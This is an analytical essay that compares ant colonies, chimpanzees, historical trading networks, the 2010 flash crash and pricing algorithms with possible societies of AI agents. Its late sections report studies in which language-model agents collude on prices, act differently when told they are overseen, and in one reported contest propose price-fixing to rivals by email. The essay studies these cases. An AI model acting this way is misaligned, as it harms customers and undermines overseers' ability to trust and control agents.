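Argentine ants do not all cooperate with one another. *Behavioural and chemical evidence for multiple colonisation of the Argentine ant* found two of these giant colonies in South Africa's Western Cape, whose ants differ in both chemistry and behaviour.

Cooperation within giant ant colonies may not last. *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva* found that relatedness between nestmates ranged from 0.29 to 0.86 in the ant's native range but did not differ from zero in the United States. When relatedness is zero, helping a nestmate no longer helps a worker's own genes, so selfish behaviour should spread. Some biologists therefore suspect that giant colonies are an evolutionary dead end, and they point out that no species lives this way everywhere. However, relatedness depends on which ants are used for comparison,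 and ants in one giant colony can still be related to each other relative to a rival colony.

AI agents could recognize each other by a shared password or digital certificate, as ants do by smell, and this could let millions of strangers cooperate. If giant ant colonies survive mainly because genetic change is slow, agents could not count on the same protection, since anyone who stole or forged the credential could exploit the whole population at once.

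### How comparison helped to settle the argument over Gombe

In the 1970s a chimpanzee community at Gombe in Tanzania split in two, and members of one side killed members of the other. Jane Goodall's team had been feeding the chimpanzees while studying them, and critics blamed the feeding. Margaret Power argued in 1991 that the way researchers restricted the food had frustrated the animals and fundamentally changed their behaviour. Nobody could repeat the events at Gombe without the feeding, so more detail about them was unlikely to settle whether it had caused the killings.

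*Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014) compared 18 chimpanzee communities with four communities of bonobos, the chimpanzee's closest relative. The records covered a combined 426 years of observation for the chimpanzees and 92 for the bonobos. Observers counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, including 58 that they saw, 41 that they inferred from strong evidence such as bite wounds, and 53 that they only suspected. They counted one suspected killing by bonobos.

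If human disturbance caused the killings, they should have been more common where people had fed the chimpanzees, where the protected area was small and where disturbance was high. Wilson and colleagues tested these three factors against three others: the number of adult males, the population density, and whether the chimpanzees were eastern or western. Of the 16 statistical models they fitted to the observed and inferred killings, the best used only the number of males and the density. It had 6.8 times as much support from the data as the model with the three human factors. The highest rate of killing was at Ngogo in Uganda, where nobody had ever fed the chimpanzees, and there were no killings at Bossou, the site that people had altered most.

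The statistics were less decisive than this suggests. The researchers could not confidently exclude five of their models, including the human-disturbance model. Only density still had a clear effect when they left out Ngogo, and only the number of males did when they added either the suspected killings or the bonobos. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected that four of the seven communities with a history of feeding by humans were towards the high end for killings. *Chimp-Violence Researchers Respond to Criticism on Cross-Check* (Horgan, 2014) includes a reply from Wilson and most of his co-authors, who pointed out that lethal aggression had occurred at seven of the eight sites without feeding, and that chimpanzees at Gombe went on killing long after the feeding ended in 2000.

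Chimpanzees kill one another even when people don't feed them, though feeding could still make killing more common. Wilson and colleagues conceded that they had no definitive answer on whether the violence helps the killers reproduce. Later evidence suggests that it can. Ngogo chimpanzees killed at least 21 neighbours between 1998 and 2008 and took over some of their land, according to Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* found that the Ngogo females then had more young and that more of their infants survived.

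A second split has since made Gombe look less like an accident. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) reports that by 2018 the Ngogo community had divided permanently into groups of 83 and 107. Over the next six years, the smaller group killed seven adult males and 17 infants from the larger one. Genetic evidence suggests that such splits happen about once in 500 years, so researchers would have learned very little if they had waited for more splits instead of comparing killings across communities.

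The method of comparing communities that differ in how much people interfere may be more useful to students of agent societies than the finding about chimpanzees. People will have designed, instructed and paid for nearly everything in the first agent society, so if it goes wrong, critics will be able to blame its makers, much as Power blamed the feeding. Answering them would take several societies with different amounts of interference, and even the comparison of 18 chimpanzee communities left some doubt.

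The finding is harder to apply to software agents. Chimpanzees usually kill when they have overwhelming numbers (in attacks between communities, a median of eight attackers to each defender), which makes killing low-risk for the attackers. An owner who can copy an agent can get such an advantage by paying for the computing. But copying could also prevent a split. The Ngogo chimpanzee community began to divide a year after the deaths of several males who may have held it together. Nobody could replace them, whereas an operator can restore a lost agent from a backup. Unlike agents that use language, chimpanzees also cannot negotiate a treaty in words. And bonobos, which are far closer to chimpanzees than any program is, hardly ever kill one another.

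## What can human organisations and history tell us?

Human organisations have the language and general competence that animal societies lack, but their members are people. Organisations could still be a precedent if they are themselves agents. List and Pettit argue in *Group agency* that companies, churches and states are agents in their own right. If this is true, the world has had a society of non-human agents for centuries, because companies and states bargain with one another, sign contracts and treaties, go to court, and fight wars.

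### Companies and states as artificial agents

The discursive dilemma is a voting puzzle in which a group's decision can differ from what its members want. Suppose a company's three directors agree to launch a product only if it is both safe and profitable.

| | Is it safe? | Is it profitable? | Launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
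| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on all three questions, the board will decide that the product is safe and profitable but that the company should not launch it, which contradicts company policy. The board can avoid this by voting only on safety and profit and acting on the result. The company then launches a product that two of its three directors oppose. Knowing the company's voting rule is more useful for predicting what it will do than knowing what most of its directors want.

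In *The Handover*, Runciman calls states and corporations robots that humans started building a few hundred years ago. They can do far more than any individual, and they "need never die". On this view, people already have several centuries' experience of living with powerful artificial agents and trying to restrain them. But he also calls corporations and states "both like and unlike AIs", as quoted by Kirkus Reviews.

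The most important difference is that a company can act only through people, who tire, leak information, refuse orders and die. Managers who want to fake safety tests need engineers to do it, and one of those engineers may refuse or call a newspaper. This check is unreliable, since many employees have kept quiet about worse things, but the law depends on it. Whistleblower protections and prison sentences for directors work only because companies are made up of people who can report wrongdoing and who fear punishment.

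A company staffed entirely by AI agents could have the same charter and voting rules but lack most of these checks. Developers can train agents to refuse some orders, but copies of one model would probably all refuse or all comply. Among a hundred human employees, one dissenter may be enough to stop an order. The history of companies is therefore better evidence that an organisation's goals can differ from its members' goals than of how easily anyone could stop an organisation of AI agents.

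### The captains of the East India Company

History is more useful where these brakes were weak, as when employees worked too far away for anyone to supervise. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. The principal wants a job done, but the agent has other interests and the principal cannot see what the agent does. The English East India Company, which received a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600, had an extreme case of it.

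The English East India Company's merchants in Asia stockpiled goods in warehouses, and its captains were supposed to collect the goods and sail home. *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (Erikson and Bearman, 2006) describes how many captains instead deliberately missed the season for the voyage home and spent another year buying in one Asian port and selling in the next, on ships that the Company was paying for. By 1680 the Company had left trade between Asian ports to individuals, and it allowed officers a good deal of cargo space for their own goods on those voyages. London was often six to eight months away, so years could pass before anyone punished a captain for staying.

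The directors demanded oaths and money bonds, and complained constantly about late ships. Fees to shipowners for the delays may have cost as much as 36 per cent of a season's profits. Edward Barlow, a ship's mate who later traded privately, wrote of how well people had kept the oath: "let their own consciences be the judge".

Captains did not record their misconduct in the Company's books, so Erikson and Bearman had to infer it. They counted a voyage as private trade if the ship stayed in Asia longer than average for its season and also returned to ports it had already visited. They excluded ships that only went back and forth between two ports, because the Company sometimes hired ships out to do this. Of 1,070 voyages between 1680 and 1764, 288 (27 per cent) met the test. The share rose to 66 per cent among the few captains with the widest experience of the regions on their route. Private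 trading required local knowledge, so this suggests that the test did detect private trade.

Erikson and Bearman then removed the 288 voyages from a map of all the Company's routes. Without them, the network for the middle of the period broke into two unconnected parts. As a control, they removed an equal number of other voyages with the same destinations, and the network always held together better. They concluded that the captains' misconduct had joined Asia's separate markets into one trading system, which nobody in London had planned. The Dutch company kept tighter control through a single headquarters at Batavia, now Jakarta, and gradually lost ground to the English.

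The control is ingenious, but it probably exaggerates the captains' influence. A voyage that returns to earlier ports makes more links than a simple trip out and back, so removing such voyages was always likely to damage the network more. Removing a voyage from a map also differs from preventing it, because other merchants might have sailed the same routes if the Company had stopped its captains. Captains' orders often allowed some leeway, so a few of the 288 may have been following orders. The Dutch comparison involves only two companies, which differed in many other ways.

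Erikson (2014), in *Between monopoly and free trade*, attributes the English East India Company's success to its policy of letting employees pursue their own commercial interests. Some uses of that freedom harmed other people. In 1753, when the Company had no official part in the slave trade, Captain Henry Kent spent months in Madagascar and took 74 enslaved people on board. An owner who judges unsupervised agents by profits could easily miss harm of this kind.

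The same thing could happen among AI agents only if their owners were unable to check on them in time. An owner can read an agent's messages within seconds, however far away it is, but nobody can read the messages of ten thousand agents that never stop working. The owner might have to rely on other agents to read them, much as the Company relied on ships' officers to carry its reports home.

The agents would also need a reason to disobey. The captains wanted money for themselves. An AI agent has no family to support or estate to buy, but it could still pursue something other than its owner's interest, because training rewarded a slightly different goal or because an outsider gave it new instructions. The captains' misconduct was so productive because they looked for profitable gaps between markets, and such an agent would not necessarily do that. The Company's history therefore gives us reason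 to expect that unsupervised agents will use their owners' resources in unplanned ways, but much less reason to expect those ways to be useful.

### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders faced a similar problem and, on one account, solved it among themselves. They were Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa, Sicily and Spain who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) who sent pepper to Palermo needed an agent there to sell it. The agent could understate the sale price and keep the difference.

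The economic historian Avner Greif argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) that reputation kept these agents honest. An agent who cheated one member of the group could expect all the others to stop hiring him. According to Greif, even a merchant in Sicily had reason to turn away a good agent who had cheated someone else in Tunisia, because it was cheaper to hire another agent.

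A merchant can keep an agent honest by paying him more than he could earn elsewhere, so that he has something to lose. In a simplified version of Greif's model, which ignores the fact that people care less about money in the distant future:

extra pay needed per season = gain from cheating once / seasons of work the agent would lose

Suppose an agent could gain 100 dinars by cheating. If he has a clean record and expects ten more seasons of work within the group, an extra 10 dinars a season is enough to keep him honest. If he has already cheated someone, a merchant who hires him anyway can offer about four seasons before trade shifts or the merchant goes out of business, and then nobody else will hire him. With only four seasons to lose, he needs an extra 25 dinars a season to stay honest. Every merchant who expects the others to shun him therefore saves 15 dinars a season by hiring an agent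 with a clean record instead, even without any loyalty to the victim. But if merchants expect only the victim to shun him, he costs no more to keep honest than any other agent, so they have no financial reason to shun him.

Nearly all the evidence comes from the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom in a Fustat synagogue where people left old papers that might contain the name of God. In one letter Abūn ben Ṣadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, complains that his correspondent is ashamed to receive his letters because of a rumour that Abūn embezzled another trader's money. In another he says that nobody in those lands will go into business with him. Abūn eventually cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network. A reputation system punishes people who are believed to have cheated, and some of them will be innocent.

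Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, called Greif's account untenable. They argued that the traders used both Jewish and Muslim courts and did business with outsiders, and that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They also pointed out that punishment by a whole group, unlike punishment by the victim alone, needs news of cheating to travel quickly and accurately, which was hard to achieve with letters carried by ship.

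Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replied that he had never denied that the traders went to court, and that the issue was how far courts kept overseas agents honest. In a main collection of 745 documents, at most six are court records of trade disputes. Known court cases over the estates of agents who died abroad outnumber those over agents' conduct by 13 to 6, although a merchant could have had many more occasions for a dispute over conduct during decades of hiring agents. About 15 per cent of the content of the letters concerns other traders' behaviour. By contrast, none of the thousands of letters in an archive from sixteenth-century Genoese merchants, who Greif thinks relied less on group reputation, tells outsiders the details of a deal.

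Some of the argument is about the meaning of single words. Edwards and Ogilvie held that someone had accused Abūn in a court of law. Greif answered that the word in the original is *majlis*, which can mean almost any place where people gather.

Counting court cases cannot settle the dispute. As Greif says, we would expect few cases if courts were useless, but also if they were so effective that few agents dared to cheat. Counting cases of shunning has the same problem, since shunning would also be rare if the threat of it kept agents honest. Edwards and Ogilvie also suspected that records from Muslim courts, which used Arabic script, were less likely to end up in the synagogue's storeroom. Greif replied that the storeroom holds many papers in Arabic script and that legal records are its largest group of historical documents.

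Greif kept to his own view when he replied to the published version of Edwards and Ogilvie's article, but they had made a concession in it. They accepted that some of the traders had formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts, although they considered this very different from his coalition. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, argued that the business community did use reputation as a group, but rather differently from how Greif proposed. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, drew on more than 200 letters to suggest that the traders didn't need to be a single close-knit group. If traders in each port know one another's business and a few strong ties connect the ports, enough news can get through to deter cheating. It seems fairly safe to conclude that reputation mattered, but it is still uncertain how well it would have worked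 without courts.

Reputation would work among AI agents only if their names were hard to replace. An agent that can cheat and then register under a new name loses no future work, so no amount of extra pay will keep it honest. Abūn could not take on a new identity, and even signed one letter with the name of his North African birthplace to stress that he was a Maghribi.

Copying also raises the question of who should bear the blame. If other agents shun every copy of the model that cheated, thousands of blameless owners lose business, although the developer gets a strong reason to fix the fault. If they shun the owner, the system is mostly the familiar one in which people and firms protect their reputations. If they shun only the copy that cheated, they achieve little, because its owner can start another.

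Greif's mechanism works even if cheats are no less honest by nature than anyone else, but it requires agents to care about losing future work. An AI agent might not, unless its training or its owner's instructions made it take that loss into account. Agents could share news of cheating in seconds, which removes one of Edwards and Ogilvie's objections but also makes false accusations easier to spread. Their point about courts is harder to answer. If the traders' reputation system depended on courts, it is weak evidence that AI agents could keep one another honest without them.

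### A society of copied minds

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, is the most detailed attempt to reason from human social science to a society of artificial minds. Hanson assumes that someone will learn to scan a human brain finely enough to run a working copy of it, which he calls an em (short for emulation), on a computer, and that this will happen before any other kind of AI can match people. He also assumes that ems are cheap to copy, that they compete strongly with each other, and that nobody understands them well enough to redesign them much, so they would think and feel much like the people they were copied from. He then uses standard economics and other social science to work out what would follow.

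One prediction is that wages will fall almost to the cost of staying alive, which for an em means hardware and electricity. Suppose an em costs £2 an hour to run and its work is worth £30 an hour. Anyone can profit by running another copy, but each extra copy makes the work less scarce and so worth a little less. Copying stays profitable until the work is worth about £2 an hour. Human wages can stay far above subsistence because it takes about twenty years to raise another worker.

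Hanson also predicts that most ems would be copies of a small number of people, perhaps fewer than a thousand. An employer who can copy the best lawyer in the world has little reason to copy the second best. Copies of the same person would form clans, whose members would trust one another more than they trust outsiders. A busy em might make copies of itself that each do one task and then end. Hanson thinks ems could learn to regard this ending as something like forgetting an afternoon.

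Such a society might change human psychology beyond recognition. Everything we know about how people respond to work, loss and death comes from people who had one body and could not be copied. Employers would also keep copying the ems who coped best with their conditions, so the population could soon be unlike the people social scientists have studied. A defender of Hanson can reply that much of economics seems to apply to hunters, farmers and office workers, despite their very different lives, but all of these people expected to die only once.

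The objection weakens some predictions much more than others. The predicted fall in wages requires only cheap copying and competition, so it should apply even to AI agents with no human psychology. These agents earn nothing for themselves, but the price of their work should fall towards what it costs to run them, unless a few developers control the supply and keep the price high. The prediction that members of a clan will trust each other depends on how a person would feel about her own copies. Applying it to AI agents has the same problem as the comparison with kin, because copies may have rival owners.

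### Agents that learned from human text

Hanson's ems inherit human psychology from a scanned brain. Language models instead learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, so human history influences them in a way that it would not influence other machines. A program that learned to trade only by playing against itself might develop tactics that no merchant ever used. A language model, by contrast, has been trained on many accounts of haggling, promising, cheating and revenge, and is likely to draw on them when it bargains. This link to human behaviour should make it more likely that some mechanisms of human societies carry over to societies of language models. Researchers have already noticed human-like patterns on Moltbook, the message board for AI agents.

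A language model can learn how people talk about a custom without acquiring whatever kept the custom going. A Maghribi merchant who wrote to denounce a cheat was warning people who had money at risk, and the cheat could lose their livelihood. A language model could write an excellent letter of the same kind, but the quality of the letter is no evidence of whether another agent would then turn down a profitable deal with the cheat.

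Researchers could test whether reputation keeps trading agents honest by letting one group trade for months under permanent names and giving another group new names every day, while keeping everything else the same. If reputation keeps them honest, the second group should cheat more. If the two groups cheat equally often, the agents may be honest for some other reason, or they may be imitating honest merchants, and the imitation could fail once the situation no longer resembles anything they have read.

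Human writing is also a biased sample of what humans have done. The Company's captains kept their private trading out of the official books, and few people wrote about the millions of deals that went well. Developers then train the models further to be helpful and to refuse certain requests, which moves them away from the human average in ways that cannot be predicted from history. Some situations have almost no human precedent. For example, no merchant ever had to decide whether to trust a copy of himself who worked for a rival, so what a model has read about that situation is mostly science fiction and philosophy.

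Models are also trained on the scholarship, which can distort tests of the analogy. Greif's argument is famous among economists and may well appear many times in a model's training data. If AI agents began to shun cheats, this could mean that similar conditions had produced the same mechanism again, or that the agents were reproducing what they had learned from accounts of it. Comparisons between ants and bees don't have this problem, because neither insect learns from research on the other.

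## What did earlier populations of software agents do?

For decades, programs have traded with one another, set prices in competition with one another and edited one another's work. Like ants, they lack language and general competence, but they resemble AI agents in working for owners whose interests often conflict. Trading programs, petrol stations' pricing software and Wikipedia's editing bots all left records detailed enough for researchers to debate.

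### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. It recovered nearly all of the loss in the next fifteen minutes, and no news about the companies explained the fall or the recovery. The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the prices of 500 large American companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000 and was traded only electronically.

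The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Prices had been swinging all day, and buyers were already scarce. The company used a program set to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

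High-frequency traders, firms whose programs can trade many times a second, were among the first buyers. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used records of every E-mini trade to identify 16 high-frequency accounts, which had handled about 34 per cent of trading over the previous three days. These firms profit by reselling quickly and avoid holding many contracts. The 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the group of slower dealers that also bought and sold all day never held more than 1,500. The fund company wanted to sell more than ten times as many contracts as the two groups combined would hold.

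The high-frequency programs soon began to sell what they had bought, often to one another. CFTC and SEC staff compared this to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, the programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

The fund company's program could not distinguish this churning from real demand. Suppose 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program tries to sell 4,500 in the next. If high-frequency programs then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 100,000, the target doubles to 9,000, even though there are no new buyers.

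By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The E-mini had lost nearly 5 per cent in three and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them until an auction set a new price. The price steadied, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its earlier level.

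The pause applied only to the E-mini, and some shares kept falling. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels.

Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether the high-frequency programs behaved unusually during the crash. They measured, second by second, how changes in the programs' holdings moved with the price, and compared the crash with the previous three days. They found no significant change in the programs' behavior while prices fell, but did find one among the slower dealers. Prices fell for only about 13 minutes, so the test could have missed a small change. If the result is right, anyone inspecting one of the 16 accounts during the crash would have seen a program trading as it normally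 did.

### Why the cause is still in dispute

CME Group, which ran the exchange, was among the first to object to blaming the market's design. It told the Senate that its markets had functioned properly and that traders exchanged 5.7 million of the main E-mini contracts that day (CME Group, 2010). The fund company's whole order was therefore about 1.3 per cent of the day's volume. According to Fortune (2016), many people criticised the regulators' conclusion that the order had set off the crash. But the daily share makes the order look smaller than it was, because the program sold nearly half of it in 13 minutes while buyers were disappearing.

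In 2015 the American government also accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London, of contributing to the 2010 flash crash. He practised spoofing, which means placing orders you intend to cancel so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes how his program kept large sell orders at least three or four price steps away from the best offer and changed them more than 81,000 times on the day of the crash. They made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders. Sarao cancelled them at 2:40 New York time, a minute or two before the steepest part of the fall. He admitted contributing to the imbalance between sell and buy orders, pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and received a year of home detention, as the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*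 (2020) reported.

Sarao's guilty plea establishes what he did, but it doesn't show whether the crash would have happened without him. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, looked at other days to see whether prices tend to fall when sell orders pile up far from the current price. They found little or no relationship, so they sided with the regulators' original account and thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash, though they conceded that they could not rule it out. Other firms' programs may have withdrawn in response to such distant orders, but outsiders can't check this because those firms keep their programs secret.

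Other researchers blame a breakdown in the connections between markets. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* offers "suggestive evidence" that the trading which normally keeps prices similar across exchanges broke down before prices collapsed. Sellers on one exchange could then reach only the buyers on that exchange. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that the fund company blamed for the crash sold most of its contracts in the minutes after the breakdown and lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by doing so.

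It is even unclear whether the five-second pause ended the fall. The price recovered immediately afterwards, but this is a before-and-after comparison of a single case, and something else changed at almost the same time. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that some trades were being reported with growing delays. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, a rule required those reports to be labelled as late, and the recovery began just after the labels appeared. Traders may have come back because they could again tell old prices from new ones. The pause may also have helped to clear the backlog, in which case both the pause and the labels mattered.

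A simulation can repeat the 2010 crash, but only with programs that its makers wrote. *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* (Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2024) describes an artificial E-mini market with a seller like the fund company's program. The simulated crash was smaller when long-term investors traded more often. It did not always grow when the seller aimed for a larger share of trading volume, or when dealers would hold more contracts. These results suggest what investigators could look for, but they cannot show what caused the 2010 crash.

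The regulators had the name of every account and the time of every trade, but the dispute is still unresolved. AI agents may leave fuller records, including written reasons for what they did, but those records still wouldn't show what would have happened if one of the agents had stayed out of the market.

### How pricing programs learn to avoid competition

Researchers can run better experiments on pricing, because they can run a small artificial market thousands of times. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let programs set prices for similar products. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not send messages. Each could see only the prices they had all charged in the previous round.

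The programs used Q-learning, a method of trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a score, Q, for every price it could charge after every combination of last-round prices. At first it mostly tries prices at random, and over time it increasingly picks the price with the highest score. After each round it updates the score of the price it has just charged:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q available next round)

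α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The last term matters most here because a price can score well on the strength of the later profits it leads to.

In the main version of the market, two sellers who compete normally each earn 0.223 a round, while two sellers who act as one monopoly each earn 0.337. Calvano and colleagues measured how much of that gap the programs closed:

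profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A seller that earned 0.32 would have a profit gain of (0.32 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223), or about 85 per cent. Across a wide range of settings for learning and experimentation, the average gain for two programs was between 70 and 90 per cent. In a typical case, the gain fell from 85 per cent with two programs to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

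High profits alone do not show collusion, since badly trained programs might have failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until the programs' strategies had stopped changing, then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own price in the next round. Both then raised their prices gradually, usually returning to near the old level within several rounds.

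This response protects high prices because a seller that undercuts its rival ends up earning less. Suppose each seller earns £10 a round while both prices are high. A seller that undercuts its rival earns £14 in the first round, then £5, £7 and £9 as the two prices fall and recover. That makes £35 over four rounds, compared with £40 for leaving the price alone. The return to high prices matters too, because an endless price war would cost both sellers far more than the original cut.

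Real shops could not easily learn in this way, because the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds against the same rival in an unchanging market. At one price a day, 500,000 rounds would take a shop almost 1,400 years. The result also depends on how the programs learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* that prices stayed much closer to the competitive level when programs also updated the scores of prices they had not charged, using estimates of what those prices would have earned. A regulator who knows only that shops use learning software therefore cannot tell whether prices will rise.

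### Petrol stations in Germany

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real market. German petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority, so the researchers had detailed prices for thousands of stations. Pricing software became widely available in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it.

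The researchers inferred adoption from sudden, lasting shifts in how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time.

They then compared the change in margins (the difference between the pump price and the wholesale cost) at adopting stations with the change at other stations. This comparison would mislead if managers bought the software because they already expected margins to rise. The researchers therefore used adoption by the rest of each station's brand to predict whether the station would adopt, since a head office that buys software for the whole country is probably not responding to conditions near one station.

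Margins rose at adopting stations that had competitors nearby, but not at those without any. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only where all the stations had adopted. In the researchers' 2020 working paper, the average increase was about 9 per cent for adopters with competitors, and 28 per cent in two-station markets where both had adopted. The increase took about a year to appear.

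The stations without competitors serve as a useful control group. Software that only predicted demand better should have helped them too, so the pattern suggests that stations changed how they competed. The delay is also consistent with programs gradually learning not to undercut each other, though managers could have learned the same thing by watching the software.

Most of the study's weaknesses come from what the researchers could not see. A new manager who changed prices more often and reacted faster would look like new software. A brand that bought software might have changed its contracts or marketing in the same months, which would make brand decisions a less reliable way to isolate the software's effect. Stations without the software could also have followed an adopter's prices upwards, and the comparison would then understate the effect. Nobody outside the companies saw the programs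 at work, so the study cannot show whether they punished price cuts as the simulated ones did. Even so, the stations provide a second source of evidence, which strengthens the earlier analogy with two shops.

### Pricing by language models

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 into a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues had used. Each round, an agent read the recent prices and its own sales and profits, set a price, and wrote down plans and observations to use in later rounds. Within 300 rounds, far fewer than Calvano's agents had needed, pairs of agents were charging well above the competitive price, although their instructions did not mention collusion.

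Small changes to the instructions had a large effect on prices. Both main versions told the agents to seek long-run profit. One version added that undercutting a rival usually sells more products, and agents given that version charged less, though still more than the competitive price. A shop owner could write either version without meaning to rig prices. The agents' written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war, and further tests suggested that this concern helped keep prices high.

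GPT-4's training data probably included accounts of price wars, so how quickly it colluded is weak evidence that agents would discover collusion on their own. Whether they discover it or learn it from training data matters less to customers, because a real seller's agent would have been trained on the same material.

Language also lets sellers reach an agreement, which Q-learning programs could not do. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had agents act as sellers in a market where both buyers and sellers name prices. Sellers that could message one another were more likely to collude. This tendency varied by model and changed when the experimenters told the agents that someone was overseeing them or that an authority wanted results urgently.

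In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed price-fixing to rival agents in a contest between vending machines. The contest rewarded the agent with the most money and gave all of them email. One contest with those incentives is weak evidence of how often agents collude, and nobody lost real money. But the behaviour differs in kind from what the petrol stations' software may have done, and an agent that emails its rivals leaves evidence of an agreement. Competition law in many countries forbids sellers to agree on prices but is much less clear about sellers that only learn to match one another.

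### Did Wikipedia's bots fight?

Wikipedia's bots are programs that volunteers run to do repetitive editing, such as fixing links or removing vandalism. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) studied ten years of edits in 13 language editions and counted reverts, which are edits that undo someone else's change by restoring an earlier version of a page. On the English edition, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each over the decade, while humans reverted other humans about three times each. Some pairs of bots undid each other's work for years. The paper presented this as unintended conflict among programs that all existed to improve the encyclopedia.

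The comparison with people overstates how prone the bots were to conflict. Bots make far more edits than people do, so they have many more chances to revert one. Also, 105 reverts in ten years is less than one a month.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the analysis with a longer record. To find out what the bots had been doing, they also read the comments that bots attach to their edits and discussions among the bots' operators. Most of the reverts were routine maintenance. A small share were real conflicts, in which two operators had given their bots incompatible jobs.

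Maintaining redirects, which send a reader from one title to another, can look like a fight between bots. Suppose editors rename an article, and a bot updates the redirects to match. A year later the editors restore the old name, and a second bot changes the redirects back. The log now shows the second bot undoing the first bot's work, although both did what the editors wanted.

A bigger example is the links between Wikipedia articles on the same subject in different languages. Each language edition used to keep its own list of these links, and bots updated the lists whenever an article moved. In 2013 Wikipedia transferred the links to a shared database called Wikidata, and bots removed a very large number of old links that other bots had added. A program that counts reverts would record these removals as a large conflict between bots, even though the bots were removing links that the shared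 database had made unnecessary.

The two teams mostly agreed about what the logs contained but disagreed about what a revert means, and data on more reverts could not have resolved that. To call a revert a conflict, a researcher needs to know what each bot was for, whether its operator objected to the change, and whether the page later stabilized. The same caution applies to the other cases. In 2010, the fund company's program responded to a high volume of trading that partly consisted of the same contracts being resold repeatedly. High petrol prices look the same in the data whether stations are colluding or paying more for fuel, so Assad and colleagues needed margins and a comparison group.

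### What carries over to AI agents

These programs share two features with AI agents that could matter a lot: they act faster than people can follow, and nobody designs the whole population. A safeguard that needed a person's approval would have been too slow to help in the last 15 seconds before the E-mini pause. The owners of the fund company's program and of the high-frequency programs never planned for their programs to affect one another as they did. Feedback and punishment also require very little intelligence, so there is no obvious reason more capable agents would be immune to them.

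This safeguard may not work for AI agents. All E-mini trades took place on one exchange, which could stop every program at once. AI agents that deal with one another through websites, email and payment services have no central point where they can all be stopped, so their dealings may be more like the trade in individual shares, whose prices kept falling while E-mini trading was paused.

Simple programs also cannot change what they are trying to do. Kirilenko and colleagues could compare high-frequency programs before and during the crash because the programs did the same task throughout and kept their holdings within fairly stable limits. An AI agent's owner can replace its goal by writing a sentence, and a message from another agent might also change its behaviour. In a crash, the agent could ask why prices were falling and then stop selling, or it could warn a thousand other agents, which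 might all sell at once. The records of 2010 show neither response.

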